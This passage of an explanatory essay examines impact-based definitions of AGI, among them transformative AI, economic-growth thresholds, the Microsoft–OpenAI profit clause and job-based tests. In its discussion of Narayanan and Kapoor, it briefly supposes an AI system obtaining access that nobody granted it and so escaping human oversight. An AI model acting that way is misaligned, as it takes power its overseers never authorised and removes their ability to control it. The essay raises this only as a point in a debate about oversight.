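- **Radically transformative AI** could do the same on a scale that radically alters measures of human progress and well-being, or reverses social trends that seemed permanent. The comparison is with the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

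A change is "practically irreversible" if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available by that time. Electricity qualifies because hospitals and trade depend on it so heavily that removing it would probably kill huge numbers of people. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also mention the QWERTY keyboard, which typists adopted in the nineteenth century and have never replaced, though permanence alone doesn't make a change important. They also consider a change's breadth, meaning how many aspects of life it affects, and its extremity, meaning how large it is for its time.

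The designers of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI development, adopted this scale. Their paper *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) suggests that generative AI was beginning to bring about the middle level of change, and it associates the radical level with AGI.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define each level by a technology's potential, not by changes that have already happened, because nobody can be sure in advance what effects a technology will have. Karnofsky similarly wrote "capable of" into his conditions. They all wanted a term that people could use before the transformation was over, so their definitions again partly describe machines, not only changes in the human environment.

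The table compares four members of the family by the five parts of a complete definition.

| Definition | Size | Speed | Breadth | Irreversibility | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's singularity | Deep enough to transform human life | Very rapid, with no figure | From business models to death | Required | Technology in general |
| Transpolitica's singularity | An unprecedented break in history | A decade or so at most | Not stated | Not stated | AI more intelligent than humans |
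| Karnofsky's rough definition | At least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | AI |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's radical level | Radical change in measures of progress | Not stated | Most important aspects of life | Required | AI, with potential being enough |

Both definitions of the singularity require rapid change, but neither definition of transformative AI does. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone date Britain's industrial revolution from the middle of the eighteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth. At about a hundred years, it was too slow to meet the illustrative 20-year rule, so AI could cause an equally large change over the same period without causing a singularity in Transpolitica's sense.

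### The argument for looking outside the machine

The case for an environmental definition rests on three premises:

1. AGI matters because of its effects on how people live.
2. Test scores predict those effects poorly.
3. A threshold belongs where the thing that matters happens.

If all of these are true, the threshold for AGI belongs in the human environment.

Some people, though, care about AGI for reasons that have little to do with daily life. A scientist may want to know whether a machine can understand the world as people do, and a philosopher may want to know whether it can suffer. The answer to either question could be yes even if homes and workplaces didn't change. A defender of the argument can reply that these subjects have other names, such as machine consciousness, and that most governments and investors ask about AGI because they expect it to have large consequences. That seems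 right, but then the conclusion applies only to people who are interested in consequences.

The claim about test scores is partly empirical, and the evidence is mixed. The jump on ARC-AGI-1, for example, came about a year before coding tools based on the same kind of model became widespread. Tests may also improve, but even a perfect test would measure only one of the things that decide how people live. If a test proved that a model diagnoses illness better than any doctor, patients would notice no difference until regulators allowed hospitals to use the model, somebody agreed to pay for it, and engineers connected it to medical records. Two countries could therefore have the same model and very different health care. A low score is more informative, because a model that can't diagnose illness won't transform medicine even if hospitals are eager to use it.

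People could define AGI by changes in human life and still use capability tests to see it coming. Doctors similarly define a stroke by what happens in the brain, but they treat high blood pressure beforehand because it is a warning sign. This distinction answers an objection to the third premise, which is that waiting for changes in human life would leave people too little time to act. Transpolitica raises this concern about the singularity, warning that once superintelligent AI has emerged, it will probably be too late to react.

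This reply works for a forecaster, who can predict an event long before it happens, but not for a legislator who wants safeguards to start when AGI arrives. She would have to write the warning sign into the law, perhaps as a level of skill at AI research, which would make an environmental definition of AGI unnecessary.

Another objection is that the word "intelligence" describes a property of a machine or a person, so a changed world can be a result of AGI or evidence for it, but it can't be AGI. Similarly, a vaccine exists before anyone receives it, and the end of the epidemic is a separate event. However, economists sometimes classify technologies by how they develop and spread. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use an established definition of a "general purpose technology" as one that starts with much room for improvement and eventually becomes widely used, with many applications and spillover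 effects. An engineer couldn't tell from an invention's design alone whether it will meet this definition.

The precedent shows that such a definition is possible, but not that "AGI" should have one. Gubrud and Goertzel both used "AGI" for a kind of machine, so an environmental definition would give the term a new meaning. In Ulam's account, "singularity" described a change in human life from the beginning, so defining it this way restores an old meaning.

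### "AGI is not a milestone"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept most of the argument's premises but would not define AGI by changes in the human environment, because they don't think AGI is a useful threshold. They explain why in *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They published it when commentators were calling OpenAI's new o3 model a kind of AGI.

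Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a true milestone for the Manhattan Project. An explosion left no doubt that the project had succeeded, and the bomb quickly affected the war and the world order. They don't expect AGI to be as obvious or its effects to be as immediate, though many people do.

To show why it won't be obvious whether a system is AGI, they imagine a far more competent future version of o3 with the same design. It can find any fact online and can download and run any program it needs. If challenged to a game of chess, it downloads a chess engine and wins. This system would outperform people at a wide range of tasks, so it would arguably be AGI on some definitions. But it couldn't learn a new skill from experience without further training, and they think it would probably fail badly at many real-world tasks. Observers would disagree about whether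 it was AGI, as they did about o3.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three groups and find a serious flaw in each. Definitions based on a machine's internal workings are hard to apply because people can't easily observe whether the machine understands the world. Definitions based on behaviour in controlled settings, usually benchmarks, encourage companies to build systems that pass the tests but may not be useful.

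Their discussion of impact-based definitions bears most directly on the environmental proposal. Their example is the OpenAI Charter's standard of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Since they care about effects, they call this standard "potentially very useful". If AI met it, nobody could deny that AI mattered. But they insist that it describes the state of the world, not a property of an AI system. In their view, it would be a "category error" to test a model alone in a laboratory and ask whether it outperforms people at their jobs.

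Medical research is their main example. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher on its own depends partly on whether society lets AI systems run large experiments on people. They think society shouldn't and won't, so AI will not do the whole job however capable it becomes. They expect similar but less extreme obstacles in nearly every occupation.

They also argue that nobody will know whether AI could automate real-world work until it has spread everywhere, because no simulation captures enough of the real world's complexity. This goes too far, since a health service could try an AI system in ten hospitals for a year and learn much more than it would from a benchmark, before the other thousand hospitals adopted it. Their argument is still partly right, because such trials would miss what happens when whole industries reorganise around a technology.

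Capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, differs from power, the ability to modify the environment. Capability belongs to the system, while power depends on what people allow the system to do. Narayanan and Kapoor find both in a description of "powerful AI" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Proving unsolved theorems is a capability, while ordering materials and giving directions to people are powers that an owner can grant or withhold. The same model might have read-only access to files in one office and control purchasing in another.

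On these terms, an environmental definition measures power that AI systems or their users have already exercised, while a benchmark measures capability. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this distinction that people can keep AI under human oversight at any level of capability, so there is no critical point at which control becomes impossible. This conclusion is much more doubtful than the distinction. A system clever enough to obtain access that nobody had given it, as Vinge's imaginary prisoner does, would turn its capability into power without anyone's consent. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies have strong business reasons not to release AI without adequate oversight, and that regulation can strengthen those reasons.

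Narayanan and Kapoor hold that nobody can determine at a system's release whether it will be transformative, because its effects depend on later decisions. People could therefore recognise AGI only in retrospect. Muehlhauser disagrees, and thinks a transformation can be practically guaranteed decades before it becomes visible. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if steam power had been enough to cause an industrial revolution, the Romans would have had one. It also required other inventions, institutions and political conditions, and for AI many of these are still undecided.

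They call impact-based definitions "not useful for practical purposes" because such definitions don't help people anticipate where a slow process will end. That is true for anyone who needs a trigger for action, but the definitions have other uses. Karnofsky was deciding which problems to fund decades ahead, so he needed a clear description of the outcome he was worried about. Historians also date the industrial revolution in retrospect and still find the concept useful.

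The essay's practical advice follows from treating AGI as a non-event. If a company declares that it has built AGI, businesses should keep testing products carefully, and governments should help people put existing AI to productive and safe use. Export controls on chips might delay China by a few months, which would hardly matter if the benefits take decades to arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor make one exception for unlimited self-improvement, which they concede is possible and want early warning systems to detect. They note that definitions of AGI don't capture this ability, since a system could be AGI but far from improving itself, or could improve itself without being AGI.

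### How fast AI spreads

Nearly all of this advice depends on the claim that AI will take decades to change the economy. Narayanan's slides on the underlying research, *AI as Normal Technology*, separate the process into stages. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early users try it, and finally people and organisations adapt to it. Benchmarks measure the invention stage, but most of the change in the human environment comes in the last stage.

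Narayanan and Kapoor observe that electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to go through these stages. Workers needed training, firms had to reorganise, and governments had to write new rules. Even in the industrial revolution, annual growth averaged below 3%. The period was extraordinary because growth continued for so long. At 2% a year, an economy becomes about seven times as large in a century.

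Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that AI could transform society as much as electricity did in a much shorter time, because it works with information technology that people already have. Electricity companies had to run wires to every building, whereas a new AI model can reach anyone with a phone on the day of its release.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* examines another part of the slow view, the claim that each round of AI progress must wait until the last one is widely deployed, because developers learn from real use. Believers in faster progress could answer that some skills, such as writing code, are easier to develop in the laboratory. They could add that a superhuman AI programmer might have picked up general skills, such as planning, that carry over to other fields without much user feedback. Nobody knows how far these skills would carry over.

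Adoption figures partly support the fast view. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that only 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026, with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States. For the United States, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* gives a higher figure, with 62% of Americans reporting that they used generative AI in May 2026.

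Two measures of American adoption, taken a few months apart, therefore differ by a factor of two. A definition that required half of Americans to use AI would be met on one measure but not the other. Environmental definitions have their own version of the harness problem, and would have to specify the survey as well as the threshold.

People also use generative AI less than the headline figures suggest. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's data, nearly 90% of users do so every week, but only a quarter, or about one American in six, use it every day. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, a series of national surveys, found that in late 2024 about 27% of employed people had used generative AI for their job in the previous week, but that it assisted with only 1% to 7% of all working hours. It saved 1.4% of working hours, or about 34 minutes in a 40-hour week if spread evenly over all workers.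 Models have improved a lot since then, so the share is probably higher now.

People can therefore adopt AI quickly while society changes slowly. Half of a country can try a chatbot within three years while its schools, courts and working hours stay nearly the same. The evidence so far favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it can't show how long the deeper changes will take.

Gradual change also doesn't make a technology ordinary. The industrial revolution was gradual, but its results were not normal. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of moving from "impacts arrive gradually" to "this is continuous with past technologies" and then to "AI is normal technology". In a later guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the word "normal" may have misled some readers, and that they never meant to trivialise the work of adapting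 to AI.

The speed of diffusion also determines how much the choice of definition matters. If machines could do most jobs in 2030 and had remade daily life by 2032, capability and environmental definitions would give nearly the same date for AGI. If daily life were not remade until 2060, a generation could grow up and start work after AGI had arrived by the capability definition but before it had arrived by the environmental one.

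## Economic growth and profit as the measure

Governments measure economic output more carefully than almost any other part of the human environment, which makes it an obvious basis for an environmental definition of AGI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft suggested such a definition in *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that people who compare AI to the Industrial Revolution should first show comparable economic growth. He dismissed AI companies' own announcements of AGI and said, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%."

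He gave a second version at the annual meeting of Madrona, a Seattle venture capital firm. Under this "formula", AGI has arrived "when, say, the developed world is growing at 10%", a rate he said "may have been the peak of the Industrial Revolution" (GeekWire, 2025).

Poorer countries can grow quickly by adopting methods that richer countries already use, which is largely how China grew by about 10% a year for three decades after 1978. The developed world has fewer such methods left to copy, so 10% annual growth there would be better evidence of something new than 10% growth worldwide.

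Nadella was also vague about inflation. He told Patel that 7% growth might be enough, or 5% after inflation, and he seemed to think that the developed world's usual growth of about 2% disappears once inflation is taken out, though that figure is already adjusted. The adjustment matters for a threshold because American output before adjustment grew by at least 10% in 2021, when prices were rising fast and the economy was recovering from the pandemic.

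Nadella's criterion specifies only two of the five parts of a complete environmental definition: size and speed. He wanted productivity gains across many industries but didn't set a figure for breadth. He also didn't say how long the growth must last or how anyone would show that AI had caused it.

### How fast 10% would be

Growth during the Industrial Revolution never came close to the 10% a year that Nadella asked for. It averaged below 3%, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, and economic historians' estimates for Britain start at around 1% in the late eighteenth century.

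An economy growing at a rate g doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Small differences in the rate add up to very different economies:

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after ten years, starting from 1 | Time to grow as much as 2% does in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 | 100 years |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.6 | 41 years |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 | 21 years |
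| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 | 7.5 years |

At 10% a year, someone who started work at 20 would see a century's worth of ordinary growth by age 41. At 5%, which Nadella also mentioned, that much growth would take a whole career.

Short bursts of growth don't have this effect. Inflation-adjusted American output grew by more than 15% a year from 1941 to 1943, as the country used idle workers and factories to make weapons. A definition of AGI that required only one year of 10% growth would therefore have been met during the Second World War.

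### Explosive growth

Economists who study advanced AI often use a higher threshold. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year. World growth had averaged about 3% in recent decades, so 30% is a tenfold acceleration, which researchers often use as a criterion for transformative AI. The exact cutoff is arbitrary, but it is far enough above China's 10% that copying richer countries couldn't explain it.

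Davidson takes such growth seriously because AI might restart the feedback loop between output, population and ideas in Kremer's model, which broke when families began having fewer children. If AI systems could do people's work, including research, their owners could spend extra output on chips and robots, so more output would again mean more workers. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible.

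Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* explains the economics in a simple form. Capital means machines, buildings, software and other things that people use to produce goods and services. Once capital no longer needs workers, output is proportional to the amount of capital:

Y = A × K

Here Y is output per year, K is the stock of capital, and A is how much each unit of capital produces in a year. Suppose every $100 of machines produces $30 of output a year. The owners reinvest half of that output, and $5 worth of machines wears out. The stock of machines grows by $10, or 10%, a year, and output grows with it. If better technology doubles A, so that the same machines produce $60, growth rises to 25%. If technology keeps improving, growth keeps speeding up. Today's economy doesn't work this way, because a second excavator adds little for a crew with only one driver.

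Robin Hanson derived even more extreme growth rates from economic history, which his 2000 paper described as a sequence of growth modes, each with a steady doubling time. In round figures from his 2008 article, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Growth therefore sped up nearly 280-fold at the first transition and 60-fold at the second. If another transition sped growth up by similar factors, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Even if it doubled only every three months, it would grow 16-fold each year.

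By this standard, Nadella's 10% growth would hardly be a new mode, since it would only halve the present doubling time. Even at 30% growth, the economy would double less than six times as fast as it does now.

Two transitions are a very small sample, however, and nobody has good figures for the output of hunter-gatherers. Economic history may also have no distinct growth modes. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) notes that the Industrial Revolution appears almost exactly on trend on a graph of world output against doubling time. This suggests a smoother acceleration, although AI Impacts calls the analysis very crude and takes no position. If growth comes in modes, the economy could pass the 10% and 30% growth thresholds in quick succession on its way to much faster growth, whereas on a smooth curve it might take years to get from one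 to the other.

### One sector that machines can't enter

The formula Y = A × K assumes that machines can do everything. Suppose instead that a town has 100 workers, half making furniture and half looking after elderly people. Each worker produces one unit a day, and the residents always want equal amounts of furniture and care, so the town produces 50 units of each a day.

Machines then take over all the furniture-making, and the 50 furniture workers retrain as carers. The town now produces 100 units of care and 100 units of furniture. Its output has doubled, but it can't grow further because nobody wants more furniture without more care, even if the machines could make a million pieces a day.

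More generally, if machines take over a fraction f of the work and people still do the rest, output can become at most 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as large. The same limit applies to speeding up a program when one part can't run any faster. A decade of 10% annual growth makes an economy 2.6 times as large, so automation alone could produce that growth only if machines took over at least 61% of the work. A decade at 30% would require at least 93%. In both cases, growth would then stop unless machines took over more of the work or people became more productive at the rest.

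With the same machines, the result changes if the residents are more willing to accept furniture in place of care. Suppose they always spend half of their income on each, whatever the prices. Economists would then represent the town's overall output as the square root of the product of furniture and care. Care can still only double, but if the machines double their production of furniture every year, overall output grows by about 41% a year without limit.

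The two towns would also divide their income differently. In the first, furniture becomes almost free and nearly all spending goes to the carers, so wages take a growing share. In the second, the owners of the machines keep receiving half of the income. If people were even more flexible, the owners' share would rise towards 100%.

A machine that matched people at everything could presumably look after the elderly. There might still be bottlenecks, because some residents would insist on a human carer, the law might require one, or land and energy might run short. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of medical research is similar, since society may refuse to let AI run large experiments on people.

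### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) examines whether the economy is nearing a boundary after which improvements in computing and AI would make growth accelerate sharply. He considers the main question to be how easily information can substitute for conventional inputs such as labour.

An approaching economic singularity should show up in several statistics. Futurism reports that in an early version of Nordhaus's paper, only two of seven indicators were moving in the expected direction. Capital's share of income was rising, and so was the share of computers and software in the capital stock. But at the rates Nordhaus observed, each would have taken about a century to become dominant. Productivity growth was slowing down when it should have been speeding up. He concluded that the singularity was not near, and he kept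 that conclusion in the version published in 2021.

That was before ChatGPT. Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates the exercise every month with 12 indicators, most of them for the United States. It keeps three of the six tests in Nordhaus's 2021 paper:

| Nordhaus's test | Why it would point to a singularity | What the Stanford lab does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Growth no longer has to wait for workers | Drops it, because estimates are hard to maintain and interpret |
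| Productivity growth rises | Machines improve faster and faster | Keeps it: neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Machines do more of the work | Keeps it: strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | Machines accumulate quickly | Drops it, because better machines could have the opposite effect |
| Information capital's share rises | Computers and software become the main kind of capital | Keeps it as three indicators: two mild, one strong |
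| More productivity growth escapes official accounts | New benefits don't appear in sales | Drops it until the lab has its own measure |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also tracks indicators such as interest rates, which should rise if people expect to be much richer soon and see less reason to save. Seven indicators are neutral, three are mild evidence of takeoff and two are strong evidence. Overall, the lab sees "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present".

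"Strong evidence" is weaker than it sounds. The lab estimates each indicator's trend up to 2019 and simulates how it might have varied if it had stayed near its 2010 level. A reading counts as mild evidence if it exceeds at least 80% of the simulations and as strong evidence if it exceeds at least 95%. An indicator can therefore count as strong evidence just by continuing to rise as it did before generative AI, and both of the strong ones have done so. Chance alone would also put two or three of 12 unrelated indicators in the mild or strong categories.

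The most informative indicator may be one of the neutral ones, the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. The lab calculates this share across the whole supply chain. If it reached 100%, machines would be making electronics, and the machines that make electronics, without human labour. The share has been flat or falling slightly, which fits an economy where people are still the bottleneck, though factories could change later than AI software does.

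### What output statistics get wrong

Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, is the market value of what a country produces, so it largely leaves out anything free. Suppose a tenant used to pay a lawyer $300 for a letter to her landlord, and now gets one just as good from a free chatbot. She saves $300, but GDP falls by $300 until she spends the money on something else. Even then, GDP includes what she buys but not the letter. The Stanford lab hopes to fill this gap with a measure called GDP-B, which values free goods by asking people how much they would accept to give them up.

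GDP also doesn't count free time. If AI doubled what people produce in an hour and everyone chose to work half as long, GDP would stay the same, even though few changes would affect people's lives more.

Economic growth can lag long after a new technology arrives. Nadella told Patel that the real obstacle to deployment is changing how organisations work. Before email and spreadsheets, he said, a company like Microsoft compiled its forecasts from faxes and office memos, and the new tools were useful only once people reorganised that process. The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that he could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s. Even after growth picks up, statisticians need several years of data, which they often revise, to tell a lasting change from a good year.

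Growth can also rise before AI has been useful to anybody, because building a data centre counts as output. Suppose a country with a GDP of $30 trillion spends $600 billion more on data centres than it did the year before. This could add up to two percentage points to growth, even if the computers were never used. The increase would be smaller if the country imported the chips, since statisticians subtract imports from GDP. But construction can't sustain growth for long, because spending would have to keep rising. If it stayed at the same level the next year, it would add nothing more to growth.

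Nadella saw this problem and told Patel that the growth "can't just be supply-side". At Davos in January 2026, he said that talking only about technology companies would be a "tell-tale" sign of a bubble (The Hans India, *AI benefits must be passed to all*). In July he still insisted that AI must lift GDP (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*). By November he was calling himself "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AGI is a serious prospect, at least in terms of its economic effects (Slashdot, 2026, *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now*, citing The Verge).

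Measured growth can also come from accounting. Ireland's GDP rose by about 25% in 2015, mainly because multinational companies moved valuable assets there, but Irish people did not become 25% richer. World GDP growth can also be misleading about who benefits. If a group of countries with a quarter of the world's output grew by 34% while the rest grew by 2%, the world economy would grow by 10%, even though growth in most countries would be nothing unusual.

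Economic growth works worst as a measure when AI causes a catastrophe. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed a tenth of humanity, output would fall sharply. By Nadella's criterion, AGI would then seem further away, even though AI had changed the human environment more than ever before.

Some of these faults are easy to repair. A rule could subtract investment in AI itself and require ten years of 10% growth, after inflation, in most developed countries. Such growth would be strong evidence of an enormous change. But slow growth is much weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because people might be taking the gains as free services or free time, or might be suffering a disaster. Benchmarks have the opposite weakness, since failing a test of basic abilities is often stronger evidence about a system than passing it.

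### The $100 billion definition

Profit is also a number that accountants already calculate, and for a time Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly used it to define AGI. Their original agreement could have cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, because people in the industry thought AGI was a fantasy.

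Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, was not concrete enough for a contract. He quotes a December 2024 report by The Information on a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under the agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The companies had not published the agreement, and The Information relied on documents that OpenAI had given to investors.

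The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit requirement as an addition to a capability test, so OpenAI would have had to meet both. The wording is also open to dispute. A system might have "the ability" to generate $100 billion before anyone had earned it, in which case the companies would have been arguing about a financial forecast.

The size of the threshold had little to do with intelligence. OpenAI had capped the profits that its early investors could receive, and $100 billion was roughly the total they could collect. The rule protected them from losing money if OpenAI declared AGI early. That was a sensible purpose for a contract, but it makes profit a strange measure of a machine:

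- Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in 2024 alone, mostly from advertising. A company can therefore earn that much without AGI.
- A company that earned $10 billion a year from an unchanging product would reach a total of $100 billion in ten years. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, make a similar point, that simply attributing income to a product would turn the threshold into a waiting period.
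- If several companies had equally good AGI, competition could drive prices down until none of them made much profit. Their customers would get most of the benefit.

Profit is an even less direct measure of change in the human environment than GDP, because it depends on how much of a product's value the company keeps. A company with a monopoly on a mediocre product could meet a profit threshold for AGI, while one that gave away a product that transformed medicine could miss it.

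### From a panel to fixed dates

Under the terms before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature declaration (Fortune, 2025). Nadella's company therefore stood to lose from such a declaration when he dismissed self-declared AGI in favour of 10% growth. This gave him a reason to prefer a threshold that nobody would reach soon, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

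The October 2025 agreement moved the final decision on whether AGI had been reached from OpenAI to an expert panel. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first (OpenAI, 2025). The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* notes that the companies did not reveal who would be on the panel, what criteria it would apply or what AGI meant.

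A panel makes it harder for one side to manipulate the decision, but it doesn't change which answer each side wants. Suppose OpenAI owed Microsoft a fifth of its revenue and took in $50 billion a year. OpenAI would then pay Microsoft $10 billion for each further year before verification, even if the models hadn't changed. Fletcher and Khan argue that a threshold like this may reward postponement, vagueness about what a system can do, and gradual changes to the definition.

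Outsiders can also have a financial or legal interest in the answer. Fletcher and Khan describe court filings in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, which claimed that GPT-4 and two related models had already achieved a form of AGI. Few AI researchers would have placed the threshold there, but the definition had legal consequences, so there was a reason to argue that OpenAI had already crossed it.

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. On April 27, Microsoft announced a revised deal. OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement didn't mention AGI. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was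 gone, and The Decoder reported the same.

About four months later, Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Under the published terms, his remark no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft, and no panel had to decide whether he was right, though a year earlier the same remark might have started a dispute over billions of dollars.

Microsoft and OpenAI could give up on defining AGI because they mainly needed to know who would be paid, how much and for how long. Dates and a cap on payments settle those questions better than any definition of intelligence. Others who tie money to AGI may be able to do the same. Governments can't replace the AGI threshold with a date as easily, because a dangerous system could arrive before the date or long after it.

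## Replacing human work and running without humans

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In it, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years, so OpenAI needed a definition that people could apply before AGI was built. The definition refers both to what machines can do and to what the economy values, which puts it between a capability definition and an environmental one.

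### What the Charter leaves open

People still measure new models against this wording, although heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that Sam Altman's latest principles for the company focus less on the future and more on the present. The policy analyst Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, partly because the model couldn't do some useful things, such as running a vending machine at a profit. Such failures don't rule the model out, because the Charter's definition covers only "most" work. Her stronger reason is that AI agents still lag behind people at learning on the job and at long-term memory, which nearly every job requires.

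Almost every term in the definition requires a decision:

- "Highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs a person to approve every step. But managers check human work too, and the Charter doesn't say how much checking is too much.
- "Systems" is plural, so a thousand narrow programs might qualify together.
- "Outperform" doesn't mention cost. A machine that drafted better contracts than any lawyer, but used $1 million of electricity on each, would outperform lawyers and have no customers. Karnofsky's condition about jobs avoids this problem by requiring roughly the cost of employing people.
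- "Economically valuable work" presumably includes plumbing and nursing, since the Charter doesn't limit it to work at a computer. It is less clear whether it includes raising one's own children, which is valuable but unpaid.
- "Most" could refer to occupations, workers, hours or money.

Counting jobs and counting wages can give opposite answers. Suppose a town has 600 clerks who earn $30,000 each and 400 engineers who earn $60,000 each. A machine that outperforms all the clerks and none of the engineers covers 60% of the jobs but only 43% of the wages.

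Measuring by money is also a problem because automation changes prices. Suppose a country spends $60 million a year on office work and $40 million on building work, and AI then outperforms people at all the office work. Competition between AI companies cuts the price of office work by 90%.

| Situation | Spending on office work | Spending on building work | Office work's share |
|---|---|---|---|
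| Before automation | $60 million | $40 million | 60% |
| Price falls by 90%, customers buy the same amount | $6 million | $40 million | 13% |
| Price falls by 90%, customers buy three times as much | $18 million | $40 million | 31% |

AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work when that work is valued at the old prices but not at the new ones, although the machines are equally good in both cases. Customers would have to buy nearly seven times as much office work for it to make up half of all spending again. So if the definition uses current prices, AI can fail to meet it because AI lowered the price of the work.

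Karnofsky avoided this problem by fixing the list of jobs and wages at 2016, but a fixed list becomes easier to satisfy as the economy changes.

Narayanan and Kapoor take the Charter to describe a state of the world, but its other passages fit better if AGI is a capability. OpenAI writes about "building AGI" and separately about influencing its "deployment", which suggests that AGI would exist before anyone deployed it. OpenAI also expected AI to have a broad impact on society before AGI arrived, so it can't have used "AGI" to mean that impact.

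### Jobs as a test

In his lecture slides, Nilsson lists two ways to know whether a computer is intelligent: the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and his own 2005 employment test, which measures the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample jobs include convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. The employment test is easier to meet than the Charter's definition in one respect, because machines only have to do the work acceptably, not better than people. It is harder to meet than most recent definitions in another, because it includes physical work such as cleaning.

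Nilsson recognized that engineers could raise the fraction by building a separate machine for each job, and he argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. A tester couldn't distinguish one such system from many special-purpose machines by the fraction alone, and would also have to find out whether each machine was built for its job or taught to do it.

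The AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" that includes learning as part of the test. A judge designs several days of work for a subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, who has a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom. The judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls while giving it feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

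Ng wants judges to invent the tasks and keep them secret until the test begins, so that developers can't tune their models for those tasks. He borrows the judges' freedom to choose the tasks from the original Turing test but drops its goal of fooling the judge. When the Loebner Prize competition ran that test, imitating human typing errors helped a program more than intelligence did.

The design handles leaks and training for the threshold well, and it tests the ability to learn a job, which Cotra thinks current agents lack. But its pass condition is too weak. Ng considers AGI to be AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, but success in a call centre shows only that a system can learn call-centre work. He could require passes from, say, 50 judges who each choose a different occupation. Two such panels might still set tasks of very different difficulty, so the test would be harder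 to repeat than a benchmark.

Ng would be pleased if every system failed. He worries that inflated claims about AGI lead students to avoid whole fields of study and chief executives to fund the wrong projects, and he thinks a public failure would correct their expectations.

### Feasibility and adoption

Feasibility is whether AI could do a job at an acceptable cost, and adoption is whether anyone uses it to do that job. Suppose an AI interpreter is as accurate as the best court interpreters and costs a tenth as much. Automation is then feasible, but courts will keep hiring people if the law requires a certified human.

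Adoption can also happen without feasibility in the Charter's sense, which requires AI to outperform humans. A shop might replace its telephone staff with a chatbot that serves customers worse, because the shop saves more in wages than it loses in sales.

The employment test and Ng's test require only feasibility, or slightly less, because neither limits cost. The Charter also requires only feasibility if it describes a capability, but it requires adoption if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it describes the world. Nadella's criterion of 10% growth requires adoption, because an unused machine adds nothing to output.

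To measure feasibility, somebody has to give AI the work and judge the result. Employment figures aren't enough, because the number of court interpreters could hold steady even if machines could interpret, and the number of telephone staff could fall even if machines were no better on the telephone.

### Freelance projects

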